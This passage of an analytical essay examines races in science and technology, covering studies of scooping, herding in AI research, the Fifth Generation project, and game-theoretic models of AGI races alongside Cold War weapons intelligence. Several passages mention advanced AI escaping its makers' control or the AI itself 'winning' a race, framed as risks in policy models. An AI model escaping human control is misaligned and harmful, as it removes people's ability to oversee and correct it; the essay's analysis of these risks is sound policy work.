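The companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examines how this hurry affects the research. The two economists used facts available before each project began, such as the number of existing papers on the protein, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished those projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of the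 results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality here means how well the experiment and the model of the protein meet technical standards.

Two findings make it likely that racing itself lowers quality. To test whether important proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who published only about 20% of them in journals. Among these groups, quality fell less as a protein's promise rose. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers told that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer checks.

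Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage, at an estimated cost of $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971. They could do this because a poor protein model does little harm before someone improves it.

In this study, proteins that more people worked on also tended to be more promising. This finding is a little circular, though, because Hill and Stein measure promise by predicted citations, and popular subjects attract citations partly because many people work on them.

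### Can competition spread researchers out?

Some philosophers think that the desire for credit makes scientists less likely to crowd into the same approach. Philip Kitcher set out the idea in 1990. Suppose 20 scientists want to solve a problem, and there are two approaches they could take. There is a 60% chance that the answer lies in approach A, a 20% chance that it lies in B, and a 20% chance that it lies in neither. One competent person working on the right approach is enough to find the answer.

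Suppose 20 scientists can each choose between two approaches to a problem, A and B. If they all choose the approach most likely to be right, they will all work on A and solve the problem 60% of the time. If they want to be first, some will switch to B, because each person on A has only a 3% chance of winning, while the first to switch has a 20% chance. People will keep switching until 15 are working on A and 5 on B, when everyone has a 4% chance. The group then solves the problem 80% of the time, although each member is thinking only about credit.

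Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that this helps to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so it makes sense to give little credit for it. In the example, if everyone who found the answer received full credit, nobody would have a reason to leave A.

The data on scooping complicate this argument because the loser still gets 44% of the citations, which makes a crowded topic more attractive than it would be under winner-take-all rules. Scientists therefore have less reason to spread out than the philosophers assumed, although their exaggerated fear of being scooped may partly make up for this. Kitcher also assumes that scientists know the odds for each approach, but real scientists may learn them from each other and so make the same mistake. Even in the example, 15 people do work that one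 could have done.

*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) used computer simulations to study scientists who learn from each other's experiments. In some conditions, the community was more likely to reach the truth when its members knew less about their colleagues' results, although it took longer.

Research on stomach ulcers shows how researchers can follow one another away from a correct idea. Early in the 20th century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, because he had used a stain that did not reveal them. Most researchers then dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. If fewer people had read the 1954 paper, somebody might have kept looking.

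Other modellers object that Zollman's result holds only in special conditions, such as when the better option is only slightly better, and that telling scientists to communicate less would usually be bad advice. But an experiment with real people gives the result some support. For *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems. Groups whose networks passed on information less efficiently consistently found better solutions, probably because their members did not all adopt the first good idea. Working apart can therefore help researchers find better answers, as well as making their agreement more convincing.

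### Has AI research narrowed?

AI researchers read each other's work very quickly, and much of their field now depends on deep learning, a technique that trains networks of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain, on large amounts of data. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) examined the topics of AI papers up to August 2020. The variety of topics grew strongly after 2012 but stopped growing around 2017, even though the number of papers kept rising rapidly. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other research and concentrated on deep learning. Research at some of the most prestigious American universities was also rather narrow.

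More recent evidence broadly supports this. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the technical terms in randomly chosen pairs of papers. Computer science papers became steadily more alike between 2015 and 2025, while the similarity of physics and mathematics papers barely changed. The trend in computer science began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. It is consistent with the earlier finding that variety within AI was still growing in 2015, because computer science as a whole becomes more uniform when researchers from its other branches move into AI.

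Many researchers have moved into large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found 16,193 LLM papers at 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted papers at five major AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year, or under 4% of the year's total, had a keyword about language models. By 2025 there were 3,720, or 19%. Even specialists would have had trouble predicting such surges. Khanbayov and Kurban designed a warning system for them, and only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge.

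A sudden rush like this could be herding, or it could be researchers responding independently to the same impressive result. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and anyone could try it. We can't tell from paper counts how many researchers were persuaded by the evidence and how many by each other.

An idea's popularity can depend on the available hardware as well as its merit. Klinger and colleagues describe the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that ideas in AI win or lose a "hardware lottery". Researchers had many of the main ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but lacked computers fast enough to make good use of them. The chips that eventually solved the problem were designed for video games. Once deep learning worked, companies invested in more data and better chips for it, which made it harder for other methods to compete.

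*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that "Homogeneity kills research" and that the dominance of LLMs has narrowed the search for alternatives. It also argues that LLMs' errors multiply as their outputs get longer, which makes them unreliable on long tasks. The second criticism no longer holds up well, since the best models now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The first may still be right, because nobody knows how well the neglected methods would have done with the same money.

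### The Fifth Generation project

In the 1980s, most AI researchers expected intelligent machines to reason with facts and rules that people had written down. Companies were buying expert systems, which were programs containing rules collected from specialists such as doctors and engineers. Japan decided to build a new kind of computer around this approach.

Japanese planners presented the Fifth Generation project at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The following April, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute to carry it out, with researchers on loan from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba and other companies. The researchers had ten years to develop computers that could hold a conversation, translate documents, interpret pictures and give expert advice.

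The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, a computer told that all mammals breathe air and that whales are mammals can infer that whales breathe air. Existing machines could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences per second. The Japanese wanted between 100 million and 1 billion, and planned to achieve this by running many processors at once.

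Foreign governments took this seriously, because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips with the help of an earlier government project. In a 1983 book called *The Fifth Generation*, the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. American companies had already begun to set up a joint research organisation, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. DARPA aimed to develop a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. Britain's Alvey Programme, also launched in 1983, had £350 million from government and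 industry.

None of the programmes achieved its main aims. The Japanese institute did build parallel computers that ran logic programs very fast, and it trained a generation of researchers. But when the project ended in 1992, having spent roughly $400 million, its machines could not converse, translate or see as the planners had hoped. Ordinary computers had improved so much that few people wanted specialised ones, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. DARPA's vehicle could follow roads slowly in good conditions, and the agency dropped it in the late 1980s. Alvey got British companies and universities to work together, but in 1990 Fujitsu bought control of Britain's largest computer maker.

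DARPA's research did contribute to a scheduling program that the US military used to move supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and officials said the savings repaid the agency's whole investment in AI. But three governments, with many of the world's leading experts, had spent large sums trying to build intelligent machines, much of it on an approach that could not produce them. Anyone who argued in 1983 that thinking computers must be close because so many capable people were working on them would have been wrong by decades.

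Counting experts would have been just as misleading about neural networks, the approach that succeeded. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for Japan's public broadcaster, published a pattern-recognition network that was an ancestor of modern image-recognition systems. Six years later Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, the method by which such networks learn from their errors. The Fifth Generation project relied on logic rather than neural networks.

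Most machine-learning researchers remained doubtful for another quarter of a century. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) reports that these researchers thought deep networks needed too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network built by Hinton and two of his students, won a well-known image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the best rival. The systems that now write software and prove theorems developed from the approach that most researchers had doubted.

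Herding among AI researchers does not show that their current view is wrong. The Fifth Generation's supporters could mostly point only to plans, whereas anyone can now use AI products, so the case for AI's feasibility no longer depends on how many experts believe in it. It is less certain how much further the same methods will go, and the number of people who expect them to succeed should count for little in judging that.

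### How quickly can a field turn?

AI researchers have changed direction quickly, which might suggest that a field held together by fashion would be easy to stop. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before deep learning took off. Over the following ten years, both conferences came to resemble a third that specialised in deep learning. Researchers who stuck to their old subjects published more papers, but the papers did less well. After 2013, a paper that was 10 points closer to its author's earlier work, on a 100-point scale, ranked about 2 percentile points lower for citations. The shift to language models was even faster, taking about three years.

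But in both cases people moved towards something that worked better, or that at least offered more citations and money. None of this evidence shows researchers abandoning a method that was succeeding. Enthusiasm for expert systems faded in the late 1980s because they were expensive to maintain and had disappointed their customers. Disappointing results can end a fashion, but a warning that the technology is dangerous is a different kind of reason for researchers to stop, because it gives them no reason to expect their next paper to fail. It may even be a sign that the technology is powerful.

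AI companies today sell products that work, but they are also spending money because they expect AI to become much more capable. If investors stopped expecting this, the largest projects could shrink within a year or two, but the existing models and published methods would remain. Neural network research survived decades of neglect because a few stubborn people kept working on it. A change of fashion would therefore be more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

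How quickly a field changes direction also depends on who has to change their mind. Bao and colleagues found that previously successful researchers were slower to adapt, and they cite evidence that funding agencies move more slowly than conferences. Academic AI has thousands of researchers and many sources of money, but only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and most of the people who do this work would have to stop if their employers did. A few decisions could redirect that part of the field very quickly, unless the companies were too afraid of each other to make them.

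## When does competition prevent everyone from stopping?

A company or country that wants to stop building a technology may keep going because it fears its rivals. Whether that fear is a good reason depends on what the rivals would do if they were not afraid either. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that look the same from outside because everyone is racing in both.

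### Two kinds of race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe both situations with one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and racing, which means going faster and taking fewer precautions. Suppose getting AGI first is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth 2. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 6. A country that races alone has a three-in-four chance of being first, so it can expect 8 and its rival 4. But if either country races, both lose some of this expected value, because hurried AGI is more likely to escape control, help someone make terrible weapons or set off a war.

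If the cost is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races gets 7 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the other races too. Both therefore race and get 5, although they would each prefer the 6 they would get if both held back.

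If the cost is 3, the payoffs change.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. If the other country holds back, a country gets 6 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If the other country races, it gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Either mutual restraint or a race can therefore persist, because neither country gains by switching alone.

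"They will not stop" therefore means different things in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, it means that the rival's interests favor racing even if it is certain that we will stop, so reassuring it is useless. In an assurance game, it means that the rival races because it expects us to, and we confirm that expectation if we race in response. Bessent has said that the United States can't pause because China won't. Taken at face value, his remark describes an assurance game.

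### How much trust does stopping require?

In the second table, a country should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If the harm from a race were 10 instead of 3, it would need to be only 20% sure. Each side therefore needs less confidence that the other is keeping its word when a race would be worse. Katzke and Futerman make this point in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) against the view that an agreement on superintelligence would need perfect inspections.

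They also argue that superintelligence creates an assurance game for the same reason that people want to race for it, which is its power. Anyone who thinks it could defeat a great power's armed forces should also think it could destroy its makers if they lost control of it. A rival that expected the project to succeed might start a war to prevent it. Even if the project did succeed, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. A country that took these risks seriously would not want superintelligence even if it had no competitors.

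But a country might still build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse their decision.

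*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before each side would prefer to pause if it knew the other would. If nobody builds superintelligence, nobody gains or loses anything. If one side builds it while the other pauses, the builder either wins or causes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 10%, since 90% × 1 equals 10% × 9. Above 10%, each side does better by pausing if the other pauses. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%.

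Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others think that any agreement would be unstable because being months behind could mean being behind for ever. The essay replies that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose. That is correct, but how bad losing is still affects how much trust a pause requires. If losing is as bad as winning is good, then on the essay's assumptions a side that sees an 11% chance of catastrophe should pause only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will. At a 20% chance, it needs to be only 44% sure, but this rises to 80% if losing to the rival would be as bad as the catastrophe itself. The loss Aschenbrenner fears therefore does not turn the race from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make a joint pause very hard to achieve.

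A prisoner's dilemma doesn't have to end in a race either, if the two sides meet repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that agree to hold back, but will both race permanently if either is caught racing. In the first table, a country that cheats gets 7 instead of 6 if AGI arrives before the other side notices. If the other side notices first, the agreement collapses and the cheat can expect 5. Since the possible gain and loss are equal, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the other side finds out, ignoring any profits along the way. The speed of detection can therefore matter as much as the size of the prize.

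### More competitors, earlier arrival

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled a technology race in which firms compete for a patent. Each firm decides how much to invest. Investing more raises its chance of success at any moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. As more firms enter, each invests less because it is less likely to win, but the first success usually comes sooner.

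Suppose one firm working alone would succeed at a rate of 10% a year, for an average wait of ten years. If there were five firms and each cut its investment until its rate was only 6%, their combined rate would be 30% and the average wait would be three years and four months. If one of the five then dropped out and the others changed nothing, the average wait would increase by ten months. The others would probably invest a little more in response, so the real delay would be shorter. The inevitability argument is therefore right that one firm's departure from a crowded race makes little difference to the date, but a rule that applied to all five firms would make a large difference.

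Loury also found that firms tend to invest more than is good for society, because each firm ignores the loss to rivals whose work would become worthless if that firm won. The only harm in his model is wasted money.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added the possibility of disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

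- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

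Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, *µ* is 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Each team will choose a safety level of 0.5, so the AI will cause a disaster half the time. If one team cut its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by one point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would also add one point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and so lose 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change.

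With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so it bears the cost of its own carelessness less often. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The paper plots the risk for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. When *µ* is 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
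| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, and two mildly hostile teams take no risks if they know neither team's capability. Risk rises when teams know more about capability. A team that knows it is weak may neglect safety to gain speed, and a leader that can see a rival close behind may do the same to stay ahead. When *µ* is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 33% risk if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's. However, adding teams does not always increase the risk. If capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

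The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or *µ* for real AI companies. The model also doesn't let any team stay out of the race. One of the teams always builds the AI, just as one of the two countries always gets AGI in the model of Abraham and colleagues. These models can show that a race is dangerous, but because they assume that somebody will build the technology, they aren't evidence that nobody can stop.

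### When should rivals know how they compare?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. They add a variable, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% when *m* is 50.

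Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive, because cutting a few precautions can then change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when *m* rises above 6, at which point a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. They illustrate the theory with historical races, such as the one after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, but a few chosen cases can't test it.

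This result need not count against inspections, because knowing who is ahead is different from knowing whether anyone is breaking an agreement. A published test showing that two companies are almost level could make both hurry, whereas an inspector's report that neither is training a larger model gives both a reason to wait.

Later models also suggest that the gap between rivals matters. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up if its rivals are only moderately hostile. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology. It can work without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it is possible only if the gap is within certain sizes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*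 (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

### One optimist is enough

A dangerous technology can arrive even if nobody is racing and everyone means well. In 1859, when Australia had almost no wild rabbits, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying they "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and chose not to, but that made no difference once Austin did.

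If any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10%, that chance is about 65% for ten people and 88% for twenty.

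The 65% figure supports the inevitability argument less than it appears to, because it falls short of certainty and was calculated as if our own choice were a matter of chance. If we are one of the ten and decide not to go ahead, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will. If we go ahead because the technology is probably coming anyway, we make it certain and remove the 39% chance that no one would have built it.

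The formula also shows what would reduce the risk. It assumes that people judge independently. If all ten shared their evidence and reached the same conclusion, with a 10% chance of being wrong, the overall risk would fall from 65% to 10%. High costs reduce the number of people who can act. If only three of the ten could afford the project, the risk would be 27%. A supplier that all ten depended on could stop everyone by refusing to sell, although it could make the same mistake as its customers. If enforceable rules reduced each person's chance of going ahead to 1%, the risk would fall to just under 10%.

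Advanced AI has some of these features. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020. Very few of them could pay for the largest training runs, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. But these limits may not last, since better algorithms are likely to let people build superintelligence on more widely available hardware. The chance that someone goes ahead also grows over time. If each of ten developers had an independent 1% chance of going ahead every year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so within a decade.

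Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be slower to act alone, and should defer to laws, customs or a majority vote. They count the biologists' moratorium before Asilomar as a success for this approach. They also admit that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting against their peers' wishes. Conformity would be a poor rule in a society that already suppressed new ideas. The case for conformity is stronger when many people can act, the harm would fall on everyone, and nobody could undo it.

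### What if the AI wins?

Katja Grace's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023) argues that comparing AI development to an arms race is misleading. In a classic arms race, one side can hope to get ahead and win, but if a company or country builds a superintelligence it can't control, the winner may be the AI itself. Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might go first.

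Grace lists several facts that a simple race model leaves out, including how much the danger grows when another competitor speeds up. In both tables above, a second racer adds nothing to the harm. Suppose instead that the harm is 3 if one country races and 6 if both do. A country with a racing rival would get 0 by racing too and 1 by holding back. It would do best to hold back whatever its rival did, so "they will not stop" would be no reason to race. The crowd on the ice is in this position if a second runner makes the ice much more likely to break.

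She also points out that the people making the decisions may gain from a race that is bad for everyone else. Most of us don't care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but their investors do.

Grace's argument may not hold in practice, because leaders act on their own beliefs about the danger and may not share Grace's. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence to dismiss the risk as science fiction. Others might believe the risk is real and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red".

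One country's doubt about the danger may be enough to cause a race. Suppose Country 1's leaders put the harm from a race at 1 and Country 2's leaders put it at 3. Country 1 will race whatever Country 2 does, and Country 2 will race in response, though it would have preferred mutual restraint. Evidence that convinced Country 1 of the danger would help more than a promise from Country 2. Belief in the danger is fairly common among the people who run AI companies. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Musk and Dario Amodei have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. If they mean it, and think a catastrophe would be much more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer that everyone pause.

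### When are binding rules out of reach?

In most of these models, a race is a better reason to want binding rules than to keep building, although people usually cite it as a reason to build. Suppose a regulator could fine anyone who raced in the first table. A fine of more than 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine of more than 2 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Both sides would then get 6 instead of 5, and neither would pay the fine. In an assurance game, rules can work with little or no punishment, since their main purpose is to convince each side that the other will comply.

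A company that says it would stop if its rivals had to stop has given a reason to support rules that would make them all stop, even if it also has a reason to keep racing until those rules exist. This doesn't apply to a company that would rather race than see everyone stop, perhaps because it expects to win or thinks the danger is small. But that company is building because it wants to, not because its rivals prevent it from stopping.

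Rules are easiest to make when one government has authority over all the competitors, so a race between American companies is a weak reason for the United States to go without rules. Nobody can reliably enforce a fine against a country, and agreements between countries depend on each side being able to see what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but inspectors who see too much may learn secrets that would help their country win a war. Agreements are most likely when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden activity from ordinary business and when that activity isn't closely integrated into the rest of the economy or the armed forces.

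Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets this condition because it would need the largest data centres. They are probably too optimistic, since AI companies use the same kinds of chips and data centres to train the models they sell. Inspectors would have to find the data centres and also judge which training runs were too dangerous.

Countries can't establish binding rules, at least for a time, if nobody can detect cheating before the cheat has won, if inspections would expose secrets that a country must protect, if the technology is so cheap that too many people can build it, or if a government whose cooperation is essential doesn't believe in the danger. Requiring everyone's consent makes agreement even less likely. If ten countries must all ratify a treaty and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten will is only 35%. This is the unilateralist's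 curse in reverse, because a single refusal can block the agreement. A treaty that takes effect once the few countries with advanced chips and data centres have joined avoids most of this problem, if the others can't soon build their own.

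## Can the belief that a rival will build it make itself true?

In an assurance game, each side will race if it expects the other to, so a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a real race. The mistake is hard to detect during the race because both sides keep their work secret. But historians can now compare what American leaders believed about three weapons programmes with what their rivals were doing. Germany had largely given up on an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans feared around 1960, and Soviet physicists really were working on a hydrogen bomb.

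### The German bomb

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that an atomic bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Many Allied scientists assumed Germany was building a bomb too, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was still there.

*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of American fears of a German bomb to mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues and might have started sooner.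 His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped him argue for speeding up his project.

Compton was right that the Germans knew a bomb might be possible, but wrong about what they would do. In 1942 they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort they could not spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg had miscalculated or was not eager to build a bomb, but in either case capable people had considered the same physics as the Americans and made a different choice.

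The evidence reached the Allies slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere, partly because its agents could account for Heisenberg's movements so easily. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite doubt remained. That November, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers following the Allied armies across Europe, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The capture came eight months before the first American test, but Groves was not fully convinced until spring 1945.

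Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler. When he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Wellerstein says Rotblat was the only scientist at the laboratory to do so, and notes that other factors may have contributed to his decision.

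*Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why the others stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared damaging their careers. Rotblat thought the majority had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection, four decades later, of colleagues he disagreed with, but it suggests that the project could continue without the fear of Germany that had brought people into it.

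Good intelligence about the German program might have made a difference in 1942, because the Americans were then deciding whether to move from research to production. It came too late, in 1944, when the project already had factories, a staff and a new target. The United States used its bombs against Japan in August 1945.

The mistake about Germany also helped start a race with the Soviet Union. In May 1945 the leaders of the small Soviet atomic project were asking for about 400 more people for their main laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet physicists could have made a bomb without American secrets, though more slowly.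 They would probably have built one eventually, but their work before Hiroshima would not have produced one by 1949.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In response, American intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate that the missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from this estimate. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

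The agencies disagreed about its size. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* described three possible Soviet programmes. Under the two larger ones, the Soviet Union would have enough missiles by early 1961 to threaten American bomber bases. Army and Navy intelligence thought the smallest was closest to the truth.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Number in 1961 |
| --- | --- |
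| Joint forecast, early 1960 | 140–200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| First-generation launchers actually deployed | 4 |

The agencies made their "sharp downward revision" in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), after new sources, including satellite photographs, gave them much better information. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, predicting about 250 launchers by mid-1963 in a copy of the same estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The figure of four comes from a later estimate published by the State Department.

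Lack of information explains only part of the error. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, and their estimates of the Soviet ICBM force were more accurate, though they did less well on shorter-range missiles. The U.S. Air Force, which gave the highest figures, would also have received much of the money for a response. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles they did not have. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but that its cause was the impression Soviet missile and space flights had made on everyone, including analysts. The agency was defending its own record, but the argument is plausible.

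The Kennedy administration kept expanding the American missile force after the gap disappeared from the estimates in 1961, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union decided to match the Americans. In Holloway's view, Soviet leaders did not need so many missiles for military purposes but thought the United States would not treat them as equals otherwise. The large Soviet force that Americans had feared in 1960 did appear later in the decade, partly in response to the missiles the United States had built to counter it.

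Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He was probably right about the size. But better intelligence would hardly have prevented the build-up altogether, since the government kept approving missiles after correcting its estimate of Soviet forces, and the armed forces and their supporters in Congress wanted missiles for other reasons too.

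### The hydrogen bomb

Even a correct belief that a rival is developing a technology can affect what the rival does. The best documented example is the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and designers can increase its power almost without limit by adding more fuel. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the Super.

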